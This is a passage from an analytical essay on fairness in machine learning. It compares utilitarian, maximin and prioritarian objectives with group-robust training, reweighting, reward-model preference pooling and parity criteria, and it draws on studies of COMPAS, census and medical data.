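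Diana and colleagues give figures for one such conflict, using the COMPAS data on reoffending. A false positive, a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend, can lead to mistaken imprisonment. When they minimised the overall error rate, the highest false positive rate in any group was about 37%. Limiting that rate to 5% in every group raised the overall error rate to 39%. Eliminating false positives, which an algorithm can do by predicting that nobody will reoffend, raised it to 44%. A utilitarian who thinks wrongful imprisonment is much worse than wrongful release could prefer either of the less accurate algorithms.

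Rigobon concludes that anyone who thinks greater accuracy has made an algorithm less fair must believe either that accuracy is a poor measure of utility or that maximising total utility is unfair. A utilitarian can accept the first belief and welcome a better measure, so only the second is an objection to total utilitarianism.

### Objectives between the sum and maximin

Rigobon's own objective covers the range between the two:

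L = (1/λ) × log[(e^(λℓ₁) + e^(λℓ₂) + … + e^(λℓₙ)) / n]

Here λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. As λ approaches 0, L approaches the average loss. As λ grows without limit, the largest loss dominates and L approaches the maximum. Applied to the example above, it gives these results:

| λ | Best prediction | Squared error for the majority | Squared error for the minority | Average squared error |
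|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.09 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 4.89 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| Without limit | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

During training, each person's influence is proportional to e^(λℓ), so people with larger losses have more influence. When the prediction is 1, a minority member has about 2.2 times as much influence as a majority member if λ is 0.01, and almost 3,000 times as much if λ is 0.1.

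Rigobon interprets λ through a version of Harsanyi's impartial observer. If λ measures the observer's aversion to risk, minimising L is the same as maximising the observer's expected utility. Rigobon therefore calls the objective "effectively utilitarian", though with a different measure of utility. The objective is close to the alpha family, but it responds to absolute rather than proportional differences between losses. Recording the losses in different units changes the result unless the designer also adjusts λ.

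Rigobon tested the objective on five public datasets about reoffending, a Portuguese bank's marketing, incomes in the 1994 US census, credit card defaults in Taiwan, and crime in US communities. With a simple statistical model, raising λ clearly lowered the worst individual loss but raised the average loss in the reoffending and crime data. In the other three datasets it did little for the worst-off person, and the credit card results hardly changed. When he used neural networks of up to four layers on the reoffending data instead, the average loss stayed about the same but the worst loss could fall considerably. A better model can therefore help the worst off without making the rest worse off, an option the even and uneven policies do not offer. But he measured all of this on the training data, where a flexible model can look better than it is.

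The worst individual loss may also belong to someone whose case is unusual or whose record contains a mistake. Statisticians often discard such outliers, but individual maximin bases the whole result on them.

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) describes the range between the sum and maximin as a game. One player designs a world, and an opponent then chooses which person in it the designer will be. The designer's best strategy is maximin if the opponent can pick anyone, and maximising the average if the opponent must give everyone the same chance. If the opponent can change those chances only within limits, the best strategy falls between these two. In the prediction example, if the opponent can raise the chance of being in the minority from 10% to at most 30%, the best prediction is 3, with squared errors of 9 and 49. Most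 methods for protecting badly served groups use an imaginary opponent of this kind, and differ in how much power they give it.

### When badly served users leave

An early and influential method came from a study of what happens when people can stop using an algorithm that serves them badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that a company retrains again and again on data from its current users. Speech recognition is their main example, because it makes more errors on minority accents. In each round,

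next round's users from a group = current users × share who stay + new users

and the share who stay is smaller when the group's average loss is larger. If a minority has a high loss, some of its members leave, the next version of the algorithm gives the rest even less weight, and more of them leave.

Average error becomes misleading when members of the minority leave. In the prediction example, suppose that half of the minority leaves and everyone in the majority stays. The best prediction for the remaining 950 people falls from 1 to 0.53, and the minority's squared error rises from 81 to about 90. But average error falls from 9 to about 5, because fewer people have the large error. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about Hashimoto and colleagues' model, in which overall accuracy can improve while the minority shrinks and predictions for its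 members become less accurate.

A gap in accuracy can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues began with two groups of 1,000 people and an algorithm that was similarly accurate for both. Another 1,000 people joined each group in every round, and users left in proportion to their group's error rate. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger group. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy dropped sharply after about 300 rounds.

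Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst average loss over a range of possible populations that resemble the actual one. It doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. The designer only has to state how small the smallest group might be, and the method then gives no weight to people whose loss is below a threshold and extra weight to those far above it. In the simulation, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and accuracy for the minority was 75% even when it made up only 1% of users.

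Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people. They trained text-completion systems on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five different proportions. Workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk each used one of the systems to copy out ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. From 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated how each group's satisfaction and numbers would change over time. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decline for Standard American English.

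This is better evidence about welfare than a table of error rates, because the researchers asked users how satisfied they were. It is still limited, because the workers were copying assigned tweets, so those in the minority condition did not necessarily speak the dialect, and nobody left a service over many rounds. Satisfaction also did not follow the training loss exactly. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, and the loss did not reflect this.

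The researchers warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. Someone could also feed the system bad data that looks like data from a neglected minority.

Group fairness criteria don't reliably prevent a group from shrinking either. According to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), the right criterion depends on why people leave. If users leave because the algorithm wrongly rejects them, equalising the rate of wrongful rejection across groups works better than the other criteria. In another of the paper's models, where each subgroup responds to the errors that affect it, none of the four criteria keeps the groups' shares stable.

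### Training for the worst group

If the designer knows who belongs to which group, the designer can limit the opponent to choosing among groups. This method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest average loss of any group. It does not weight groups by size, so a group of 56 examples can matter as much as one of 3,498.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tests algorithms trained to minimise average error on three tasks where a misleading pattern works for most examples. The first task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appear against water. An algorithm that relies on the background gets most pictures right but fails on waterbirds shown on land. The second is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. The third is to decide whether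 one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, when words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

| Task | Smallest group in the training data | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
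| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Accuracy for the worst group rises by 12 to 47 points, and average accuracy falls by 1 to 4. Many people who reject strict maximin would accept that exchange.

Changing the objective was not enough by itself. Without early stopping, group DRO left the worst group's accuracy on hair colour at 41.1%, the same as under ordinary training. Large neural networks can memorise their training data, which brings both the average loss and the worst group's loss close to zero. The gap between groups then appears only on new examples, because what the network has memorised about a few dozen waterbirds on land does not help it classify others. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early, or penalise complex solutions heavily, before the two objectives produced different results.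 A large model can therefore serve a minority badly even when the weights in the sum no longer affect the result, because it has learned too little about that group.

Diana and colleagues apply the same objective to groups of people and call it minimax group fairness. Their algorithm is also a game between two players. One raises the weight of each group according to its current error, and the other fits a new model to the reweighted data. After many rounds, the final rule picks one of the fitted models at random for each prediction. A second version lets the designer set a maximum error for every group and then minimises the overall error within that limit. Allowing a slightly higher error for the worst-off group can greatly reduce the overall error.

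Minimax also has a clear advantage over requiring equal error rates, because it leaves no group worse off than equality would. Suppose some model gives every group an error rate of 30%. Minimax makes the highest group error as low as possible, so no group's error rate under it can exceed 30%. On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model's group error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. A standard method for equalising errors produced rates of 38% to 39% for every group. This is levelling down in a real dataset, and it goes further than Parfit's examples, because even the group that started with the highest error ended up worse off. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends minimax in the way that leximin extends maximin, by minimising the second-highest group error once the highest is as low as possible.

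These methods apply maximin between groups but, as Rigobon observes, still average errors within each group. A group in which 90 people have no error and 10 have an error of 250 therefore counts the same as one in which all 100 have an error of 25. This means that much depends on how the groups are defined. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports tests of group DRO and resampling on four datasets, each divided in several ways. Some divisions improved fairness, while others made predictions for the worst group less accurate than under ordinary training.

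### Reweighting and collecting more data

A simpler way to protect a minority is to give its examples more weight, or to discard majority examples until the groups are the same size. In the prediction example, counting each minority member nine times moves the best prediction from 1 to 5, the maximin answer. The two answers match exactly only because the groups mirror each other. In general, giving the groups equal total weight minimises the average of their errors, which is still a sum.

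*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these approaches on Sagawa and colleagues' three tasks and a fourth, identifying toxic online comments. Average worst-group accuracy across the four tasks was 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% with reweighted groups, 78.8% with discarded examples and 80.5% with group DRO. Almost all of group DRO's advantage came from the sentence task, and discarding examples was about seven times faster. The result casts doubt on the common advice to collect more data, since discarding data helped the worst group.

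Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a clear winner:

- *Contextures* (2025) cites a large comparison in which reweighting was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. Earlier studies had found an advantage, according to that comparison, only because they had not tuned ordinary training properly.
- *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method that chooses a weight for each example individually. It outperforms group DRO and needs fewer group labels, though it is only about one percentage point better than the best earlier method using the same labels.
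- *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that group DRO generally corrects more than a cheaper method that uses a small balanced subset of the data, but takes longer to train. On one artificial dataset, it raised the minority's accuracy from almost nothing to about half, and lowered the majority's.
- *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning an existing model on a small balanced dataset can make it much more robust than fine-tuning it on a large unbalanced one.

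On this evidence, Group DRO is most useful when the groups are known in advance and a misleading pattern causes the errors. Otherwise, balancing the data provides most of the benefit with fewer resources.

Adding data can harm the group it is supposed to help. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one of twelve US hospitals and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly all reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Choosing the source with the most patients from a subgroup, or the highest share of them, did not reliably improve that subgroup's results. Patients at another hospital may differ in ways that cancel out the benefit of a larger sample. The best results came from combining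 extra data with calibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match how often the event happens.

"Reweighting" also refers to a different technique, which can reduce a minority's influence. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examines a version that aims to make the outcome statistically independent of the group. Each person's weight is the share of people who would have their combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Suppose that a minority makes up 20% of patients and that 13.5% of its members have a disease, compared with 10% of the majority and 10.7% of all patients. The method gives less weight to sick people in the group where the disease is more common, so each sick member of the minority gets a weight of 10.7/13.5, or about 0.79, while each sick member of the majority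 gets 10.7/10, or 1.07.

In simulations with these proportions, the share of sick minority patients whom the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 people in the minority. The gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases narrowed, but about three-quarters of that change came from missing more minority patients. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an official who looked only at the average would not have noticed the harm. Ionescu and colleagues simulated perfectly recorded diagnoses. If doctors had instead failed to record many of the minority's cases, the disease would look rarer in that group than it is, and the same method might correct part of the error.

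### Language models and pooled preferences

The same weighting arises when developers train a language model on human preferences. In the usual method, people compare two answers to a question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

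P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. One reward model has to fit everybody's choices, and it does so by minimising average loss over all the comparisons. Each group therefore influences the scores in proportion to its share of the comparisons.

If 900 people always choose A and 100 always choose B, the best-fitting reward model scores A above B by log 9, or about 2.2. The scores would be the same if all 1,000 people chose A nine times out of ten. So the scores do not show whether a minority firmly prefers B or everyone is slightly inconsistent, just as a total of 51,400 does not show whether anyone is at 10.

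Pooled choices can also conflict with the utilitarian sum. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit of utility for each of the 900 people and worse by 20 for each of the 100. If everyone chooses according to the formula, with their own utilities as the scores, members of the majority choose A about 73% of the time and members of the minority almost never do. A therefore wins about 66% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But B has the higher total utility, because compared with B, A gives the majority 900 more units and the minority 2,000 fewer. A person's probability of choosing B cannot exceed 100%, so the strongest preferences count for less than they would in a sum. In this respect, the method is closer to majority voting than to utilitarianism.

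A third answer, C, makes it possible to compare the alternatives. The figures here are again utilities.

| Answer | Each of 900 in the majority | Each of 100 in the minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A single reward model and the sum both rank A first. A maximin approach fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the language model to raise the average score of the worst-off group, which leads to C. A pluralistic approach does not require one best answer, so the language model can either adapt its answer to the user, which gives everyone a score of 3, or present several views side by side.

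Adapting the answer to each user resembles predicting 0 for one group and 10 for the other, and is clearly best where possible. But it requires knowing or guessing what the user wants, and it doesn't help when many people have to read the same text.

Maximin requires comparing levels of welfare between groups, but pooled choices between answers reveal only differences between scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would predict the same choices but could change which group counts as worst off. A developer therefore has to fix the scales some other way, such as by giving each group's least preferred answer a score of 0, and this raises the normalisation problems that arose in Sen's example of the disabled person.

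Worst-group training can also make a fine-tuned model less useful. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that standard DRO reduced the average loss across groups compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered the two main output-quality scores by 2.1 and 1.4 points. A modified version that changes the weights more steadily raised both scores by 1.1 points. The groups were annotation categories, not groups of people, so the result concerns the method's stability more than anyone's welfare.

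### Privacy as a reason to use the sum

Some designers choose the utilitarian sum for technical reasons. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) studies how an aid agency can decide whom to help without revealing who is poor. Each person in the model has a welfare level between 0 and 1, and aid raises it by a fixed amount, up to 1. The agency can help only a limited number of people and tries to maximise total welfare. It can either select individuals or give aid to everyone in the worst-off areas.

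Jacobsen and Kohli find that protecting privacy has little downside in a large population. Helping whole areas works better than targeting individuals when the budget is small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality between areas is high, or individual welfare is hard to predict.

They acknowledge that the sum does not depend on distribution, but use it because of how differential privacy works. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard under which changing one person's data must have little effect on what others can learn from the result. Algorithms usually meet the standard by adding random noise, and the more one person can affect a figure, the more noise it needs.

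Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 0.5 and one of them falls to 0. The sum drops from 500 to 499.5, a change that a little noise can hide. The minimum drops from 0.5 to 0. The Nash product is also 0 whenever anyone is at 0, so if the other 999 people were all at 1, the remaining person could move it from 1 to 0. Hiding changes that large would take so much noise that the figures would be almost useless. Jacobsen and Kohli therefore call the sum the natural starting point and leave the other two objectives to future work.

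Under maximin, one person's misery is enough to change the result, which makes the rule both protective and hard to keep private. Milder forms of prioritarianism, such as maximising the sum of the square roots of welfare, avoid the privacy problem that Jacobsen and Kohli describe. If welfare lies between 0 and 1, so does its square root, and one person can therefore change the sum of square roots by at most 1. In Jacobsen and Kohli's model, an agency that selected individuals could switch from the sum of welfare to the sum of square roots without changing its choices, because helping the people with the lowest welfare first maximises both.

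## Group fairness criteria judged by their effect on welfare

Group fairness criteria require equal rates across groups, but equal rates do not guarantee that anyone's life goes better. The criteria may seem to protect a minority that loses when total welfare is maximized, because comparing rates gives a small group as much importance as a large one. Several researchers have found, however, that enforcing them can lower total welfare and sometimes harms the group they were meant to help.

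### One risk threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, make the utilitarian case against parity with the example of a court that decides which defendants to detain before trial. Detention prevents some violent crime but harms the defendant and costs money. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. The expected benefit of detaining that defendant is then

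p − c

The court maximizes total welfare by detaining everyone whose p is above c and releasing everyone else. If c is 0.2, detaining someone with a 30% risk raises expected welfare by 0.1, and detaining someone with a 10% risk lowers it by 0.1. The defendant's group doesn't change either figure.

Demographic parity usually requires a separate threshold for each group. Suppose the court can detain equal shares of both groups only by detaining white defendants with a risk above 10% and Black defendants with a risk above 20%. It will detain some white defendants at 11% and release some Black defendants at 19%. Detaining one of these Black defendants instead of one of these white defendants would prevent 0.08 more crimes on average, with the same number of people in jail.

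Requiring equal false positive rates has a similar effect. Within either group, releasing ten people with a 10% risk frees nine who would not have committed a violent crime. The court can then detain 18 people with a 50% risk without increasing the number of wrongful detentions, and prevents nine crimes instead of one. The best rule therefore still detains the riskiest people in each group, but the thresholds that equalise false positive rates will almost always differ between groups.

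Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the size of these losses from the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS. They trained their own risk model without using race and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. In the table, "low risk" refers to defendants who would have been released under a single threshold.

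| What the rule equalises between Black and white defendants | Share of detainees who were low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold prevented the most crime, but it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. These figures are estimates from one county's records and use arrests to measure who committed a crime.

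The detention rates imply that Black defendants made up slightly more than half of the sample, so being outnumbered does not explain why they fared worse. A group's size has no effect on the threshold anyway, because the court can decide each case separately instead of making one prediction for everyone.

The people who lose under the sum are detained defendants who would have harmed nobody. If c is 0.2, detaining 100 people who each have a 25% risk of committing a violent crime is worthwhile, even though 75 of them would not have committed one. Parity changes how many of these 75 come from each group, but it still allows the court to detain people who would have harmed nobody in order to prevent crimes by others.

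### Unequal stakes and unreliable estimates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that a single threshold can be best for each community separately. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so the community that loses people to detention also gets much of the protection. Likewise, a borrower benefits from a loan and bears many of the costs of a default. If the costs and benefits stay within each community and are about the same for everyone, the threshold that maximizes total welfare also maximizes each community's welfare.

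This is a good answer to the worry that one community gains at another's expense, but it does not help the defendant who is jailed so that a neighbour is safer. Rawls objected to treating a whole society's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person, and this answer treats a community's gains and losses the same way.

The assumption of equal stakes is more important. In the earlier loan example, a refusal costs a majority applicant 2 units of utility and a minority applicant 30. Suppose that other people gain 10 units from each loan that the borrower repays and lose 60 from each default, and that a default costs the borrower nothing further. If p is now the probability of repayment, lending to a minority applicant changes total welfare by

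10p − 60(1 − p) + 30

This is positive when p is above 43%. For a majority applicant, the last term is 2, and p has to be above 83%. A utilitarian bank would therefore set a much lower threshold for minority applicants, even without any commitment to parity. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal costs can justify different thresholds. They also make exceptions for risk-averse decision-makers, for resources too scarce to help everyone who qualifies, and for decisions with large effects on third parties.

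A threshold also depends on accurate estimates of risk. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that applied the same cutoff score to both sexes would therefore detain some women who were less dangerous than men it released. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men for this reason.

Bad data can cause the opposite problem. If the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offences, a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. If it overstates their risk by half, a court that applies a single threshold of 30% will detain Black defendants whose true risk is only 20%. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting outcomes that are less open to this bias, such as arrests for violent crime, but say the problem has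 no easy solution.

### When parity lowers the minority's welfare

An expanded version of the same paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, uses diabetes screening as an example of a decision where there are enough tests for everyone. People who are very unlikely to have diabetes are still better off avoiding the inconvenience of a test.

Suppose a test lowers a person's welfare by 1 unit and finding diabetes early raises it by 50, so screening benefits people, on average, if their risk is above 2%. In a majority of 900 people, 20% have a risk of 5%, and in a minority of 100, 60% do. Everyone else has a risk of 1%. Screening produces an expected gain of 1.5 for someone at 5% and an expected loss of 0.5 for someone at 1%.

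| Policy | Majority screened | Minority screened | Majority's total gain | Minority's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone at 5% risk | 20% | 60% | 270 | 90 |
| Parity at the majority's rate | 20% | 20% | 270 | 30 |
| Parity at the minority's rate | 60% | 60% | 90 | 90 |

Demographic parity allows either of the last two policies. A health service that chooses between them by total welfare will screen 20% of each group, for a total of 300 instead of 180. The minority then loses two-thirds of its benefit, while the majority loses nothing. Without the parity requirement, a service maximizing total welfare would have given both groups the screening they needed.

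The minority loses here partly because it is small. Parity does not determine the common rate, and group size matters again if the designer uses total welfare to choose that rate.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues also consider a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They prove that common fairness criteria almost always lead to admissions policies that the college could improve on in both respects. One criterion they examine requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. These results give a college that values diversity a strong reason to pursue it directly. They are less relevant to a college that cares only about preparation, because it would not try to admit a more diverse class if it were free of these criteria.

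### The weights implied by an algorithm

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, connect algorithms to welfare by asking what a planner would have to value to make the same decisions. The planner distributes a limited amount of some good to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. Hu and Chen prove that, for any set of decisions an algorithm makes, some welfare weights would lead the planner to make them too. For a good that can be divided, the weights are

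wᵢ = k / mᵢ

where mᵢ is the extra utility that person i would get from a little more of the good, and k depends on how much there is to distribute. As with Sen's cake, the weighted total is highest when a little more of the good would add the same amount to it whoever received it, so a person who would gain more must have a smaller weight.

The same reasoning sets limits on the weights implied by yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a bank gives its last loan to a majority applicant who gains 2 units and refuses a minority applicant who would have gained 30. This choice maximises a weighted sum only if the majority applicant's welfare counts at least 15 times as much. An algorithm trained only for accuracy can imply such a weight even if nobody at the bank intended it.

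Some set of weights can be found to fit any possible set of decisions, so finding one does not justify the decisions. The weights are useful because they reveal a hidden discount, which the bank then has to defend. But calculating them requires an estimate of what each applicant would gain, which group fairness criteria do not need.

Hu and Chen also give a procedure for listing every way a linear rule could divide people into accepted and rejected. A planner can use it to check whether a linear rule can produce the choice with the highest welfare. The number of steps grows so quickly with the number of facts recorded about each person that the procedure is practical only for simple data.

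### Fairer by the measure, worse for both groups

Hu and Chen's main result concerns a designer who limits the gap between two groups to ε and then lowers ε. They study support vector machines, a standard type of algorithm that places a boundary between accepted and rejected applicants, and measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who are accepted.

Lowering ε tightens the fairness limit and moves the boundary, and the algorithm's training loss rises or stays the same. Small movements often change nobody's result, yet the algorithm counts as fairer. At certain values of ε, an applicant crosses the boundary, sometimes going from accepted to rejected while everyone else's result stays the same. The stricter limit then harms one applicant, helps none and makes the algorithm fit the data less well. Further changes of this kind can lower the acceptance rates of both groups.

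A designer who always prefers the smaller gap will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle. Hu and Chen confirmed this by comparing women and men in the Adult dataset, US census records often used to test fairness methods. The limit made a difference only when ε was below about 0.175. As the limit became stricter within that range, each group's acceptance rate rose at some points and fell at others, and some stricter limits were Pareto-dominated by looser ones.

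For technical reasons, Hu and Chen measure the gap with a statistic based on applicants' distances from the boundary, and limit that instead of comparing acceptance rates directly. They say many other approximations produce the same pattern. The problem can also occur with exact rates. If a bank approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other, it can reduce the gap from ten points to four by approving 42% and 38%, which is worse for both groups.

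However, acceptance is a crude measure of welfare. It counts a loan as a benefit even if the borrower will default and lose a home, and by this measure the best policy is to accept everyone. Hu and Chen's proof is a convincing argument against the assumption that a smaller gap must help somebody, but it doesn't show how often a smaller gap does harm.

### How algorithms level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that harm of this kind is a normal result of how designers enforce parity. They call it levelling down, after Parfit's objection to egalitarianism. In their usage, an algorithm levels down when it makes results worse for a better-served group even though helping others does not require it.

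Demographic parity requires groups to have equal approval rates but does not specify what the rate should be. Approving everyone satisfies it, and so does approving nobody. Designers usually choose the most accurate rule that closes the gap between groups. Reversing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Reversing a prediction that has a 51% chance of being right lowers the expected number of correct predictions by only 0.02, while reversing one with a 90% chance lowers it by 0.8. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore to reverse uncertain predictions in both groups, raising one group's approval rate and lowering the other's.

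Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it identifies 60% of future cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients. The hospital can raise the rate for Black patients to 70% by treating doubtful cases as high risk, but going further would cause more false alarms than it is willing to accept. It can still close the remaining gap by lowering the rate for white patients to 70%. The system would then miss ten more cases for every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, without finding any more among Black patients.

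Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether widely used software behaves this way by running the introductory example for Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit, on the Adult data. They enforced equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the software raised the rate of the group that had been doing worse and lowered the rate of the other. One method in IBM's AI Fairness 360 did the same with German credit records, while some other examples in that toolkit failed to improve fairness even on their own training data. Research on image recognition has found a more extreme pattern, in which most methods made recall more equal by lowering it on average for every group.

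The Fairlearn results alone do not prove levelling down, because the worse-off group gained and the other group's loss could have been necessary for that gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues recognise this and tested an alternative that avoids the loss. A minimum rate constraint requires every group's rate to reach some minimum instead of requiring equal rates, so lowering a group's rate never helps to satisfy it.

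On the Adult data, this method raised the selection rate for women to the rate for men and left the men's rate unchanged. It was less accurate than ordinary parity because it had to reverse predictions that were more likely to be right. A less demanding version gave women the same rate as ordinary parity did, also without lowering the men's rate, and was more accurate than ordinary parity. The women's gain under ordinary parity therefore did not require a loss to men, though the less demanding version left some of the gap between them. These comparisons come from training data, and Mittelstadt and colleagues expect more noise on new cases.

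A minimum rate works best when the decision-maker can select more people overall. A hospital can examine more patients, but an employer with 100 jobs cannot raise one group's selection rate without lowering another's. The Broward County comparison was like the employer's case, because every rule detained 30% of defendants. Parity there moved detention from Black to white defendants. This was not levelling down, because Black defendants benefited.

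Choosing the minimum also requires a judgement about welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that the same error can do different harm depending on how a system is used. If the police use facial recognition to look for suspects in a crowd, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. If a government uses it to check visa compliance, a missed match can make someone appear to have broken the terms of their visa. A high rate of positive decisions may help people in one case and harm them in another.

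### How much priority parity implies

Chen and colleagues approach the criteria from the opposite direction. They ask how much priority for the worse off would lead a decision-maker to choose parity, using the alpha-fair welfare functions that run from the sum to maximin. In their model, a person has utility b if rejected and a + b if selected, and the number of places is limited. Selecting someone raises the welfare score by

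((a + b)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

log(a + b) − log b, if α = 1

The best policy is to rank everyone by this gain and select from the top until the places run out.

When α is 0, the gain is a. Everyone's b still counts towards total welfare, but it is the same whoever gets the places, so it cannot affect the choice. Suppose one applicant would go from 1 to 2 and another from 0.5 to 1.3. The sum favours the first, who gains 1, over the second, who gains 0.8. With α at 1, the second has priority, because a place would multiply their utility by 2.6 and only double the first applicant's. With α at 0, whatever a person loses by being turned down affects the choice, because it is part of a, but how badly off they will be afterwards does not.

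Chen and colleagues compare a protected group, which is a third of the population and starts out worse off, with everyone else. They consider three situations, with benefits spread evenly over the ranges in the table. In the first, members of the protected group are less likely to turn a job interview into a job. In the second, some of them would gain more than anyone else from a university place. In the third, many would be harmed by a mortgage they could not repay. The last two columns give the resulting selection rates when α is 0.

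| Situation | Benefit to protected group | Benefit to others | Protected and other selection rates, with places for 25% | Protected and other selection rates, with places for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0% and 38% | 31% and 75% |
| University places | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 33% and 21% | 49% and 65% |
| Mortgages | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 11% and 32% | 26% and 77% |

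When there are interviews for a quarter of applicants, maximising total welfare gives the protected group none, so demographic parity protects it. When there are university places for a quarter, maximising total welfare already favours the protected group, and parity would reduce its selection rate from 33% to 25%. A designer who adds a parity requirement without estimating the benefits cannot know which effect it will have.

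A larger α raises the protected group's selection rate. When 60% of applicants get interviews, that rate equals everyone else's at an α of 0.833. Chen and colleagues find that parity usually corresponds to an α below 1, so someone who prefers the Nash product, where α is 1, would often select a larger share of the protected group than of everyone else. Mortgages are an exception. A third of the protected group would be worse off with a mortgage, and giving them one isn't optimal at any α, so no α leads to parity when more than two-thirds of the population get mortgages.

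Equalised odds, which Chen and colleagues apply only to qualified people, implies less priority for the badly off. They suppose that 50% of the protected group and 65% of the others are qualified. If there are places for 25% of the population, equalised odds requires selecting about 21% of the protected group and 27% of the others. If there are exactly as many places as qualified people, it requires selecting all the qualified people and nobody else, so nobody can be selected because they are badly off. Predictive parity is even less demanding when places are scarce, since nearly everyone selected from either group will be qualified.

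Parity looks like a rough compromise between maximizing the sum and stronger forms of priority in these results, but the model gives everyone in a group the same starting utility. In reality, some members of a protected group are comfortable and some people outside it are destitute. A decision-maker who knew each person's starting utility would put the destitute first whatever their group, and might or might not end up with equal rates.

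### What parity criteria offer without welfare data

All these calculations need figures that a bank or a court rarely has. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) compares group fairness criteria with theories of justice that measure people's resources instead of their welfare. Both produce a single number that outsiders can understand and verify, but both overlook differences in people's circumstances.

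The ability to verify a number matters most when the decision-maker has an interest in the result. A regulator can count how many loans a bank approved in each group. If the bank were instead required to maximise welfare, the regulator would also need to know how much a refusal harms each applicant, and might have to rely on the bank's own estimates. In the loan example, a bank that put the minority's loss at 2 instead of 30 could raise the approval threshold for minority applicants from 43% to 83% and still claim to maximise total welfare.

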